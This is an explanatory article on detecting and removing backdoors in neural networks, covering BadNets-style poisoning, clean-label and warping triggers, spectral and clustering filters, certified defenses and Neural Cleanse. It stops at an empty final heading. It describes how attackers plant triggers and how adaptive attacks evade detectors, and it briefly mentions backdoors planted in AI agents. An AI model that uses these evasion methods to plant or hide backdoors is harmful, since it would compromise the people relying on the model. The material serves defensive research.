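# Classical defenses against backdoored neural networks: finding and removing trojans

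## What a backdoor is and what a defender can examine

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behavior in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, object, word or transformation that an attacker chose in advance. The network performs about as well as one without a backdoor on inputs that lack the trigger. When a picture contains the trigger, a backdoored image classifier (a network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) returns the label the attacker wants, called the target class, largely regardless of what else the picture shows.

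Research on backdoors took off in 2017 because many users don't control every step of training their networks. Training a large network takes a lot of data and computing power, so they hire someone else to do it, download a finished model, or gather training examples from sources they cannot vouch for. Each of these gives a stranger some influence over the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network does. Because the weights are only numbers, a reviewer cannot search them for a line of malicious code.

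*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from two better-known attacks that are easily confused with them. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model, usually an honestly trained one, and the alteration depends on that model. Ordinary data poisoning corrupts training examples to reduce accuracy in general, which any routine test will show. A backdoor attacker can choose any trigger and does not reduce the model's general accuracy.

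### The traffic-sign example

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example. They took a network that finds and classifies road signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera, and a public set of 8,612 US images sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they copied some of the training images, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and relabeled the marked stop signs as speed limits. Then they trained the network on the original and altered images together, without changing its architecture. Because the pasted picture reliably predicts the label "speed limit" on the marked images, the network learns both the ordinary task and the exception in the same weights.

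They did this with three different triggers. The results, in percent:

| Network | Clean accuracy, average over sign types | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

A customer would normally test such a network on images held back from training and accept it if the accuracy reached some agreed level. Those images contain no trigger, so the test cannot reveal the backdoor, however many images it uses. The averages in the table would give the customer little reason to reject the network. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell in all three cases, by twelve points with the bomb, but noticing this requires a clean network for comparison, which a customer who outsourced the training does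 not have. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can work on a physical object that was never in the dataset, though one photograph can't show how reliably it works.

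Two of their other findings shaped the search for defenses. In a version of the network that misread triggered signs at random, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active if and only if the trigger was present. A backdoor may therefore be detectable inside a network even when its ordinary outputs look fine. They also kept the convolutional layers of the same backdoored US network and retrained the remaining layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly above the 72.7% of its counterpart without a backdoor. With the trigger present, it dropped to 61.6%, against 70.2% for the counterpart. Before the retraining, the US network had classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, so retraining on clean images had greatly weakened the backdoor but not removed it.

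### Poisoned data and tampered models

In the traffic-sign experiment, the attacker also trained the network. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this full control. Under partial control, the attacker only adds poisoned examples to a dataset that an honest trainer uses, for instance by posting them online for a data collector to pick up.

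The evidence a defender can examine depends on whether the attacker poisoned the data or tampered with the model. If the data was poisoned, the altered examples are in the training set, where an honest trainer can look for them. If the model was tampered with, the customer receives only its weights. The attacker may have trained it on poisoned examples, changed the training procedure, or written new values into the weights directly, in which case no poisoned examples exist.

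Direct editing of weights now deserves more attention than Guo and colleagues gave it when they left it out of their overview as inflexible and of limited interest. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an edit to fewer than ten neurons could plant a backdoor in an agent model, one that carries out tasks by running commands and using software tools. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the edit required no retraining and that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) for coding agents can let an attacker run code on the user's machine.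 The threat now extends well beyond image classifiers, on which researchers developed most of the classical defenses.

Attackers can also insert backdoors in other ways. Gao and colleagues list six, including compromised software libraries, collaborative training in which the central server never sees the participants' data, and faults that flip bits of the weights in memory after deployment. Inspecting the model before deployment cannot catch the last kind of attack, because the model does not yet contain the backdoor.

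### Labels and triggers

The relabeled stop signs are an example of a dirty-label attack, in which the label doesn't match the picture. Such attacks are effective but conspicuous, because a person can see that a picture of a dog labeled "bird" is mislabeled. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) measured how conspicuous they are. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how poorly each label matched the classifier's prediction. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

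A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Adding the trigger alone is not enough. Turner and colleagues found that even when a quarter of the target class carried the trigger, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the classes they tried. A network that can already recognize a bird from its ordinary features does not need to learn the trigger. The attack began to work when they also made the poisoned images harder to recognize, using changes small enough that the labels still looked plausible to a person.

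Clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and reach a lower attack success rate than attacks that mislabel the poisoned examples, according to the review in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, ranks clean-label poisons among the most troublesome threats, because a check for wrong labels finds nothing and because the poisoned examples can lie close to legitimate ones in the network's representations. A representation is the vector of activations an input produces in one of the network's inner layers, and several defenses depend on poisoned and clean examples separating there.

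Researchers report poisoning rates as a share of either the whole training set or the target class, so readers need to check which one is meant. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set. If the dataset has ten equal classes and all 100 images carry the target label, they make up about 2% of the target class. The second figure is the relevant one for a defense that examines one class at a time.

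Triggers also vary. The yellow square is a fixed trigger, meaning that the same pattern works on every image. Some backdoors, which *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) calls partial, respond only when the trigger appears on an input from a particular source class. Triggers that differ from one input to the next are a bigger problem for defenders. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) observed that the defenses of the day mostly recovered a candidate trigger and then confirmed it by pasting it onto other clean images. They trained a classifier whose triggers rarely work on images other than the ones they were made for, so this check fails. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.65% and an attack success rate of 99.32%, but it still labeled 88.16% of images correctly when they carried a trigger made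 for a different image. A defender who obtained one working trigger would learn little about the rest. Nguyen and Tran assumed that the attacker has total control of training, so their result applies to people who receive models, and much less to people who train their own.

### What each defender can check

A defender who holds the training data is in the best position. They can read every example and its label, train a trial model, inspect the representation it produces for each example, discard suspicious examples and train again. The spectral signatures method, for instance, looks for examples whose representations stand out within their class. The defender can also change the training procedure so that a small number of odd examples has less effect. Only someone who trains the model can do all this. For a bought or downloaded model, the dataset may be unavailable, and a dataset supplied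 by the seller may not be the one used to train the model.

More often the defender has a finished model and a few clean examples. With full access, the defender can read the weights and observe the activations. With query access alone, the defender can only compare inputs and outputs. Both cases are difficult because none of the clean examples will set off the behavior the defender is looking for. One approach is trigger inversion, which uses optimization to search for an input pattern that acts as a trigger. Neural Cleanse does this for every label and treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. The clean examples also let the defender check that a repair has not ruined the model.

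A defender sometimes has to run a model that may be backdoored, perhaps because there is no substitute or because no test has settled the question. One option is to repair the model without first establishing that it has a backdoor, which Gao and colleagues call blind removal. The best-known example is fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Another option is to screen inputs as they arrive. STRIP blends other images into each input and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes. An attacker must present the trigger to use the backdoor, so screening gives the defender an input that contains it, an advantage no earlier inspection has. But screening must be fast enough to be useful, as in Guo and colleagues' example of a self-driving car.

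A defender who trained the model also has good reason to apply the later checks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research program into trojan detection, concludes that robust security needs defenses at every stage of the supply chain. The program began with detecting trojans in finished models and later put more weight on mitigation.

### How to measure success

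Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right],$$

where $f$ is the model, $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ is the true label and $t$ is the target class. The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out inputs that belong to the target class already. Not every author states it: the definition that Gao and colleagues give covers all clean test inputs, and by that definition a perfectly honest classifier with ten equal classes would score about 10%.

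A good repair brings the attack success rate close to zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Researchers can measure both because they planted the backdoor themselves. In practice, a defender does not know the trigger and so cannot compute a suspect model's attack success rate, before or after repair.

Two rates measure a detector's performance. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags by mistake. The items may be training examples, whole models or incoming inputs, and how much harm a given rate does depends on which they are. A false positive rate of 5% on a training set of 50,000 images discards about 2,500 clean images, which training can often tolerate. The same rate can be a serious problem in an input filter, which would reject one clean input in twenty.

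For scanners that judge whole models there is a further difficulty, which depends on how rare backdoors are. Take a purely illustrative case. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is backdoored, and that a scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models with a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean ones, which is 495. Of the 585 flagged models, only 90 are backdoored, or about 15%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor,

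$$\Pr(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

with TPR and FPR standing for the true and false positive rates.

If half the models in a test collection were backdoored, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Only the mix of models has changed, so a high score on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to how often an alarm is correct in a public repository. A pass is more reliable when backdoors are rare. At the original 1% rate, 10 of the 9,415 models that the scanner clears have a backdoor, so a pass lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. For half of the alarms to be correct at that rate, with the same 90% detection, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

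## Cleaning training data and training safely on it

A filter for training data does not have to be precise, because training can usually tolerate losing some clean examples. The early filters let a trial network learn the backdoor from the untrusted data, then searched that network's representations for the examples that caused the backdoor.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume an attacker who can poison the data and knows the network's architecture and training method, but does not carry out the training. Their method has six steps:

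1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Take one class at a time, record the representation of every example with that label in a late layer, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction along which these centered representations vary most. This is the top right singular vector $v$ of the matrix whose rows are the centered representations.
4. Give each example $x_i$ the score $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\right)^2$, where $R(x_i)$ is its representation and $\hat R$ the class average.
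5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The reason this can work lies in the covariance, which describes how much the representations vary in each direction. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned. Let $\Sigma_{\text{clean}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}}$ be the covariances of the clean and poisoned representations, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between their two means. The covariance of the whole class is then

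$$\Sigma_{\text{class}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The first two terms average the spread inside each group. The last term, the outer product of the gap with itself, is present because the groups have different centers, and it adds variance only along the line between them. If the gap is wide enough, the class varies most along roughly that line, so $v$ points roughly along it. The defender can therefore find the direction that separates the groups without knowing which group each example belongs to.

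Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Some cutoff on the projection then has less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones below it. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the gap must be about $11\sigma$. The extra term then adds at least $5.7\sigma^2$ of variance along the gap, while the variance in any perpendicular direction is at most $\sigma^2$. By the inequality in the proof, $v$ lies within about 25 degrees of the gap. At 1%, the gap must exceed $24\sigma$. The constants are loose, and the method may succeed with a smaller gap, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

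This gap would be expected because a trigger is strong evidence for the target label, so training favors amplifying it. The method failed on raw pixels, where nothing has amplified the trigger. When Tran and colleagues added images of cars with the trigger to the cat class, the largest singular value in the network's representations rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031.

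In one of their main CIFAR-10 results, the filter missed far more poisoned images than in the others. They had added 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 images labeled as birds. The filter removed 193 of these along with 182 clean images, or 3.6% of the real birds, and left 57 poisoned images behind. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data, so the 57 remaining poisoned images were evidently too few to plant the backdoor again. Clean accuracy went from 92.3% to 92.6%. However, the defender does not know the target class, and the algorithm as printed treats all ten classes alike, so it would remove 3,750 of the 50,250 images.

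In each of the other seven attacks with 250 images, the filter missed at most 24 poisoned images, and in four it missed none. It did worst where the backdoor was weakest, which makes sense because the trial network has to learn the trigger well before its representations can distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. Natural variety within a class mattered less. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and attacked it, the filter removed every poisoned image.

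### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for two groups of representations instead of one direction. They also train a network on the untrusted data, and they collect representations from its last hidden layer. Because distances become uninformative in very high dimensions, they reduce each representation to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent components. They then use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split each class into two clusters. This should separate clean from poisoned examples because the network gives them the same label for different reasons. It recognizes the target class in the clean examples, and the original class plus the trigger in the poisoned ones.

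On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, this clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% when run on raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text.

But k-means returns two clusters for every class, poisoned or not, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The easiest test, comparing the clusters' sizes, is unreliable. Poison should form a small cluster and a clean class should split about evenly, but in Chen and colleagues' results, one clean class split 30 to 70 and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, is also unreliable because its ranges overlapped, at 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.

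A more reliable test leaves one cluster out, trains a new model on the rest and checks how that model labels the missing examples. It mostly gives clean examples the label they already had and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from. Chen and colleagues divide the number of examples that keep their label by the number that go to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The test requires another training run, but it also reveals the true class of the poisoned examples, so the defender can correct their labels and continue training. This took 14 passes through the corrected examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset for training from scratch.

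### When there is little poison

Chen and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 33% of the target class, which makes a cluster easy to see. Both filters fail at lower poisoning levels that are still well above what the backdoor needs to work. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed this in *SPECTRE* on CIFAR-10, using a single-pixel trigger on trucks labeled as deer. The filters failed even though the researchers gave every method the number of poisoned images to expect and, for activation clustering, specified which cluster held more of the poison.

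| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defense | Spectral signatures: removed, attack success | Activation clustering: removed, attack success | SPECTRE: removed, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471, 0.4% | 375, 82.0% | 500, 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103, 88.0% | 54, 90.4% | 249, 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0, 83.4% | 11, 84.2% | 122, 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed only clean ones, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than the original.

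Hayase and colleagues attribute the failure to uneven variation in the clean data. Representations of clean deer images vary much more in some directions than in others, and poisoned images often differ from clean ones in a direction where the clean ones vary little. The top singular vector then describes the natural variation among deer images and is unrelated to the trigger.

SPECTRE therefore rescales the space, so that clean examples vary equally in every direction and the gap stands out. Doing this requires the mean and covariance of the clean examples, which the defender cannot compute directly because the poison is mixed in. Robust estimation gets around this by repeatedly discarding points that distort the estimate. It needs many examples per dimension, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class for representations of 4,096 numbers, so SPECTRE first projects the representations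 onto a smaller number of directions. It then whitens them, that is, it replaces each projected representation $h$ by

$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu),$$

with $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ the robust estimates of mean and covariance.

The last step scores the whitened examples. Squared length works as a score when the poison shows up in many directions, and squared projection onto the top direction works when it shows up in one. SPECTRE uses a compromise called quantum entropy scoring, which weights all directions but favors those with unusual variance. It also uses the average score to choose the number of dimensions and to identify the target class, which it identified correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

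Scoring alone caught 131 of the 250 one-pixel images. Whitening with the ordinary covariance raised this to 203, and whitening with the robust estimate raised it to 249.

The paper's conclusion that SPECTRE succeeds in all the regimes tested is too strong, because the appendix reports failures with other pairs of classes. With a trigger spread over three pixels and 125 dogs labeled as cats, SPECTRE removed only one poisoned image, and the attack succeeded 66.8% of the time after retraining, compared with 53.3% with no defense. With 500 airplanes labeled as trucks, SPECTRE removed 374 poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the clean and poisoned representations had already merged in an earlier layer.

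### Choosing the settings

All three filters have settings that a defender must choose without knowing the attack, and settings that suit images may not suit other data. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested this for models that summarize Python functions. They tried 28 configurations of spectral signatures on each combination of three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10% of the training set). Previous work on code had mostly used the top ten singular vectors and removed a share of the training set equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate.

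In five of the nine scenarios, a configuration other than the usual one gave a lower attack success rate. The biggest improvement came with randomly generated dead code as the trigger and a 5% poisoning rate, where the best settings lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 4.29%. With the same trigger type and a 10% poisoning rate, even the best configuration left it at 99%. No configuration was best in every scenario. At a 1% poisoning rate, using ten or more singular vectors lowered the average attack success rate to about 11%, while using three or fewer left it at 98%. At the higher poisoning rates, fewer vectors did slightly better.

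These best cases are hard to reproduce in practice, because Le and colleagues found them by retraining and measuring the attack, which requires the trigger. They also looked for a guide that takes less computation. The share of poisoned examples removed, which earlier studies used, correlated only weakly with the final attack success rate (a rank correlation of 0.31). The share of clean examples among those that remain correlated much more strongly (0.76). Researchers can use this second measure to compare configurations, but computing it requires knowing which examples are poisoned, which a defender doesn't know.

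### Attacks that remove the separation

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all rely on poisoned and clean examples separating in representation space, but there were early signs that they don't always. Guo and colleagues noted in their overview that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, can leave the two groups poorly separated. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested spectral signatures against a clean-label attack in which the trigger never appears in the training images. They hid 100 poisoned images among 800 clean ones and told the defense which class to examine. For eight of ten pairs of classes, the 135 images it removed included no poisoned ones. For the other two pairs, they included 8 and 55 poisoned images. The victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network, so training could not amplify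 the trigger in earlier layers, which may explain part of the failure.

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, targeted the assumption that a backdoored network represents clean and triggered inputs differently. Their attacker controls the training and penalizes the network for any such difference. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 2,241 poisoned images, spectral signatures missed 54 in an ordinary backdoored network and 1,050 in one trained with this penalty. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was 1.5% for the ordinary attack and 97.3% for the adapted one. With activation clustering, the rates were 1.9% and 96.2%.

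The filter caught 53% of the poisoned images, but removing as many images from the class at random would have caught about 46%. Poisoned images made up 31% of the class, and the filter removed 1.5 times that share, or about 46% of the class.

This result matters most to a defender who relies on a network that someone else trained, because a defender who trains the trial network from scratch never applies the attacker's penalty. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced two attacks that also work against the second defender, since they require only poisoned data. In both attacks, the trigger alone does not determine the label, so the network has to combine it with the ordinary features of the image. Each attack used 150 mislabeled images, or 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, plus some triggered images with correct labels.

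Spectral signatures removed 13.3% of the mislabeled images in one attack and 10.0% in the other. Activation clustering removed none, and SPECTRE removed 6.9% and 0%. After filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from six older attacks in the same experiments, so it failed here because the assumption did not hold for these two attacks.

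Both attacks became much easier to detect as the number of mislabeled images approached 1,000. One of them succeeded only 76.5% of the time even with no defense, compared with 89.0% for the simpler attack it was based on. Qi and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on labels showing which representations were poisoned could still detect some difference between those and the clean ones. A better filter might therefore be possible, but it would have to find that difference without the labels.

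One defense, Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), looks at more than one layer by tracking how an input's relation to other inputs changes as it passes through the network. In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that adaptive attacks can distort this path too. They strengthen TED by using labels to track the path and giving more weight to the most informative layers. Their method is designed to catch attacks even when TED's original measurements do not separate clean and poisoned inputs. They also built a stronger adaptive attack to test it.

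### Changing how the model learns

A trainer can also leave the poisoned examples in the dataset and limit what the network learns from them, an approach that Qi and colleagues class as poison suppression. Li, Lyu and colleagues proposed one such method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, in 2021. A trigger is usually a simpler cue than the shape of a bird or a truck, so the network's error on poisoned examples tends to drop earlier. The method sets aside a small share of the examples, those the network learns fastest, and later trains the network to increase its error on them until it no longer connects the trigger with the target class. The set-aside examples need not include all the poison, since a sample of it is enough for the network to unlearn the trigger. But the method depends on the trigger being easy to learn, and an attacker can make the early drop in error less distinct by choosing a harder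 one.

In ordinary training, labeling a triggered truck as a deer teaches the network to represent it more like a deer. To counter this, Huang, Li and colleagues' Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (2022) first trains the feature-extracting layers without labels, teaching them to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. The triggered truck then tends to stay near other trucks. The method next trains a classifier on these fixed features and marks examples whose labels fit badly as suspect. Finally, it retrains the whole network, keeping the suspect images but ignoring their labels. This requires two extra rounds of training, and the label-free round is usually long.

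### Defenses with a guarantee

Every method described so far can fail against an attack its designers did not foresee. A certified defense comes with a proof that a given prediction would stay the same under any tampering within a stated limit. The two main approaches measure tampering differently.

Randomized smoothing protects against changes of limited size. The defender trains many models on copies of the data with random noise added, adds noise to the test input as well, and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, changes smaller than a computable bound cannot overturn it, because the noise masks them. Hayase and colleagues point out that defenses of this kind fail when the trigger changes the image a lot. A bright sticker on a stop sign, for example, looks small but changes the pixel values a lot. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes, but it also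 degrades the images, which lowers clean accuracy. The defender also has to train every model on the full dataset.

Partition aggregation assumes a limit on how many training examples an attacker changes, but not on how the attacker changes them. The defender divides the training set into separate groups, assigning each example by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. The defender then trains one model on each group and combines their predictions by vote. Adding or deleting one training example affects only one group, and so at most one vote.

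Suppose that 1,000 models vote on an image, with 700 for "stop sign", 200 for "speed limit" and the rest for other classes. In the worst case, each inserted or deleted example moves one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit" and shrinks the lead of 500 by two. After 249 such changes the vote is 451 to 449 and the prediction stands. One more would produce a tie. In general, a vote of $n_1$ to $n_2$ withstands at least

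$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. Altering an existing example can count as one deletion and one insertion in different groups, so the same vote is certain to withstand only 124 altered examples.

The guarantee holds for any trigger, visible or not, and for clean-label attacks. But splitting the data lowers accuracy. If the defender split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 1,000 groups, each model would learn from only 50 images, about five per class, and models that weak would rarely produce a vote as lopsided as 700 to 200. The training runs are short, but the defender has to store all 1,000 models and run all of them for each prediction. With 50 groups of 1,000 images, each model would be better, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only 24 insertions or deletions.

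## Deciding whether a trained model contains a backdoor

Someone who downloads a finished classifier cannot filter its training data or change how it was trained. Most methods for this situation look for a side effect of the backdoor that is present in the model even without the trigger.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach. Making a clean traffic-sign network classify every picture as a speed limit sign takes a large change to the pictures, because the change has to override the evidence of the sign actually shown. If the network has a backdoor with that target class, a change the size of a sticker is enough. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so they use trigger inversion to estimate, for each class, the smallest change that makes the network assign every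 picture to it.

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a color for each pixel, and the mask $m$ gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the pattern replaces the original. Applied to an image $x$, they produce

$$A(x,m,\Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta .$$

For each class $t$, the defender adjusts the mask and pattern by gradient descent to minimize

$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

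over a set of clean images. The first term is the classification loss, which falls as the model $f$ assigns more of the altered images to $t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, which falls as the mask covers less of the image. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still ended up in class $t$.

This gives one mask size per class, and the defender must then decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Take an invented model with ten classes and mask sizes of 20, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The median is 99. The distances from it are 79, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11, and the median of those, called the median absolute deviation, is 4. Multiplying by 1.4826 converts it to an estimate of the standard deviation, assuming normally distributed data. The anomaly index of the first class is therefore

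$$\frac{|20-99|}{1.4826\times 4}\approx 13.3 .$$

Neural Cleanse flags any class with an index above 2 if its mask is smaller than the median. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same class would score a little under 3, because its outlying mask size inflates the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They poisoned four themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image, and took two face-recognition models from an earlier attack with triggers covering 7%. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. In four of the six, the method flagged only the true target class. In the other two, it also flagged clean classes, 23 in a face model that recognizes 1,283 people and one in another face model.

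The recovered triggers sent more than 97.5% of images to the target class, but they did not always match the attacker's triggers, because the search looks only for a small pattern that has this effect. For traffic signs, the recovered mask's size was 14.7, close to the real trigger's 16. In one of the borrowed face models, its size was 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, and it lay in a different part of the image.

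Wang and colleagues also measured the method's limits. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 needed a mask about as large as those of the clean classes, and the index fell below 2. When more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, the small masks were no longer outliers, although the search still recovered each trigger. A trigger that works only on one source class requires a separate search for each pair of classes, which means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Even the ordinary search took 5.2 hours for the 1,283-person model, though stopping early on unpromising classes reduced this to 1.3 hours.

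Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that Neural Cleanse's outlier test cannot work with two classes. The two mask sizes are equally far from their median, so the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. They also tested Neural Cleanse on four large architectures and two datasets, with a trigger covering 3.5% of the image. It distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight combinations, flagging neither model in five and both in two. In the deeper networks, the recovered patterns looked more like typical members of the target class than like the trigger.

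### Triggers that no small patch can imitate

If the target class in the invented example had a mask of 90 instead of 20, its index would be about 1.5 and the model would pass. The test flags the class only if its mask is smaller than about 87. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by making sure that no small patch causes the model to assign all images to the target class.

Neural Cleanse searches for a single mask and pattern that work on every image. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware triggers rarely work on any image other than the one each was made for, so their backdoored models passed the test.

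The same two researchers' second attack, *WaNet* (2021), uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger. Warping moves existing content, so its effect on each pixel depends on the image, and no fixed patch reproduces it. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.55% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 94.15%. The backdoored models passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets tested, and on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits they scored lower than clean models. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same pattern for another attack, with a maximum index of 0.81 for a backdoored CIFAR-10 model and 1.32 for a clean one. Lowering the threshold would not help in such cases, because it would flag the clean model first.

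Warping weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that a trigger large enough to evade their test would be easier for people to see. Forty people who had learned how the attack works still misjudged 28% of a mixed set of clean and warped traffic signs, compared with at most 7.7% for older triggers. But this attack requires control of training. When Nguyen and Tran trained networks on warped images in the usual way, the networks learned pixel-level traces of the warping rather than the warping itself, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors.

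### When a clean model looks backdoored

A clean class can also have a small mask. In the invented example, a clean class with a mask of 85 would have an index of 2.4 and set off a false alarm. Some false alarms would occur by chance, because the threshold of 2 applies to each class separately. If clean mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% would fall below the cutoff. A clean model with ten classes would then have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 43 classes about 63%. The clean models in the original experiments produced fewer false alarms than this, but were too few to establish a false positive rate.

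Other alarms come from the model itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single faint pattern, added to almost any image, can make a classifier with no backdoor misclassify it. This pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, exploits features the network learned from ordinary data. Trigger inversion searches for this kind of pattern, and its objective doesn't distinguish a pattern an attacker planted from one that arose in ordinary training.

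Researchers in the TrojAI program, run by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), encountered the same problem and called it natural trojans. In the program's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that has learned to associate cows with grass, and warn that an attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger. Wang and colleagues took a similar view of their wrongly flagged classes, which were easier to reach than the others. Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the defender wants to know. A small mask is good evidence that a model is easy to manipulate, but much weaker evidence that somebody tampered with it.

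### Testing neurons and comparing models

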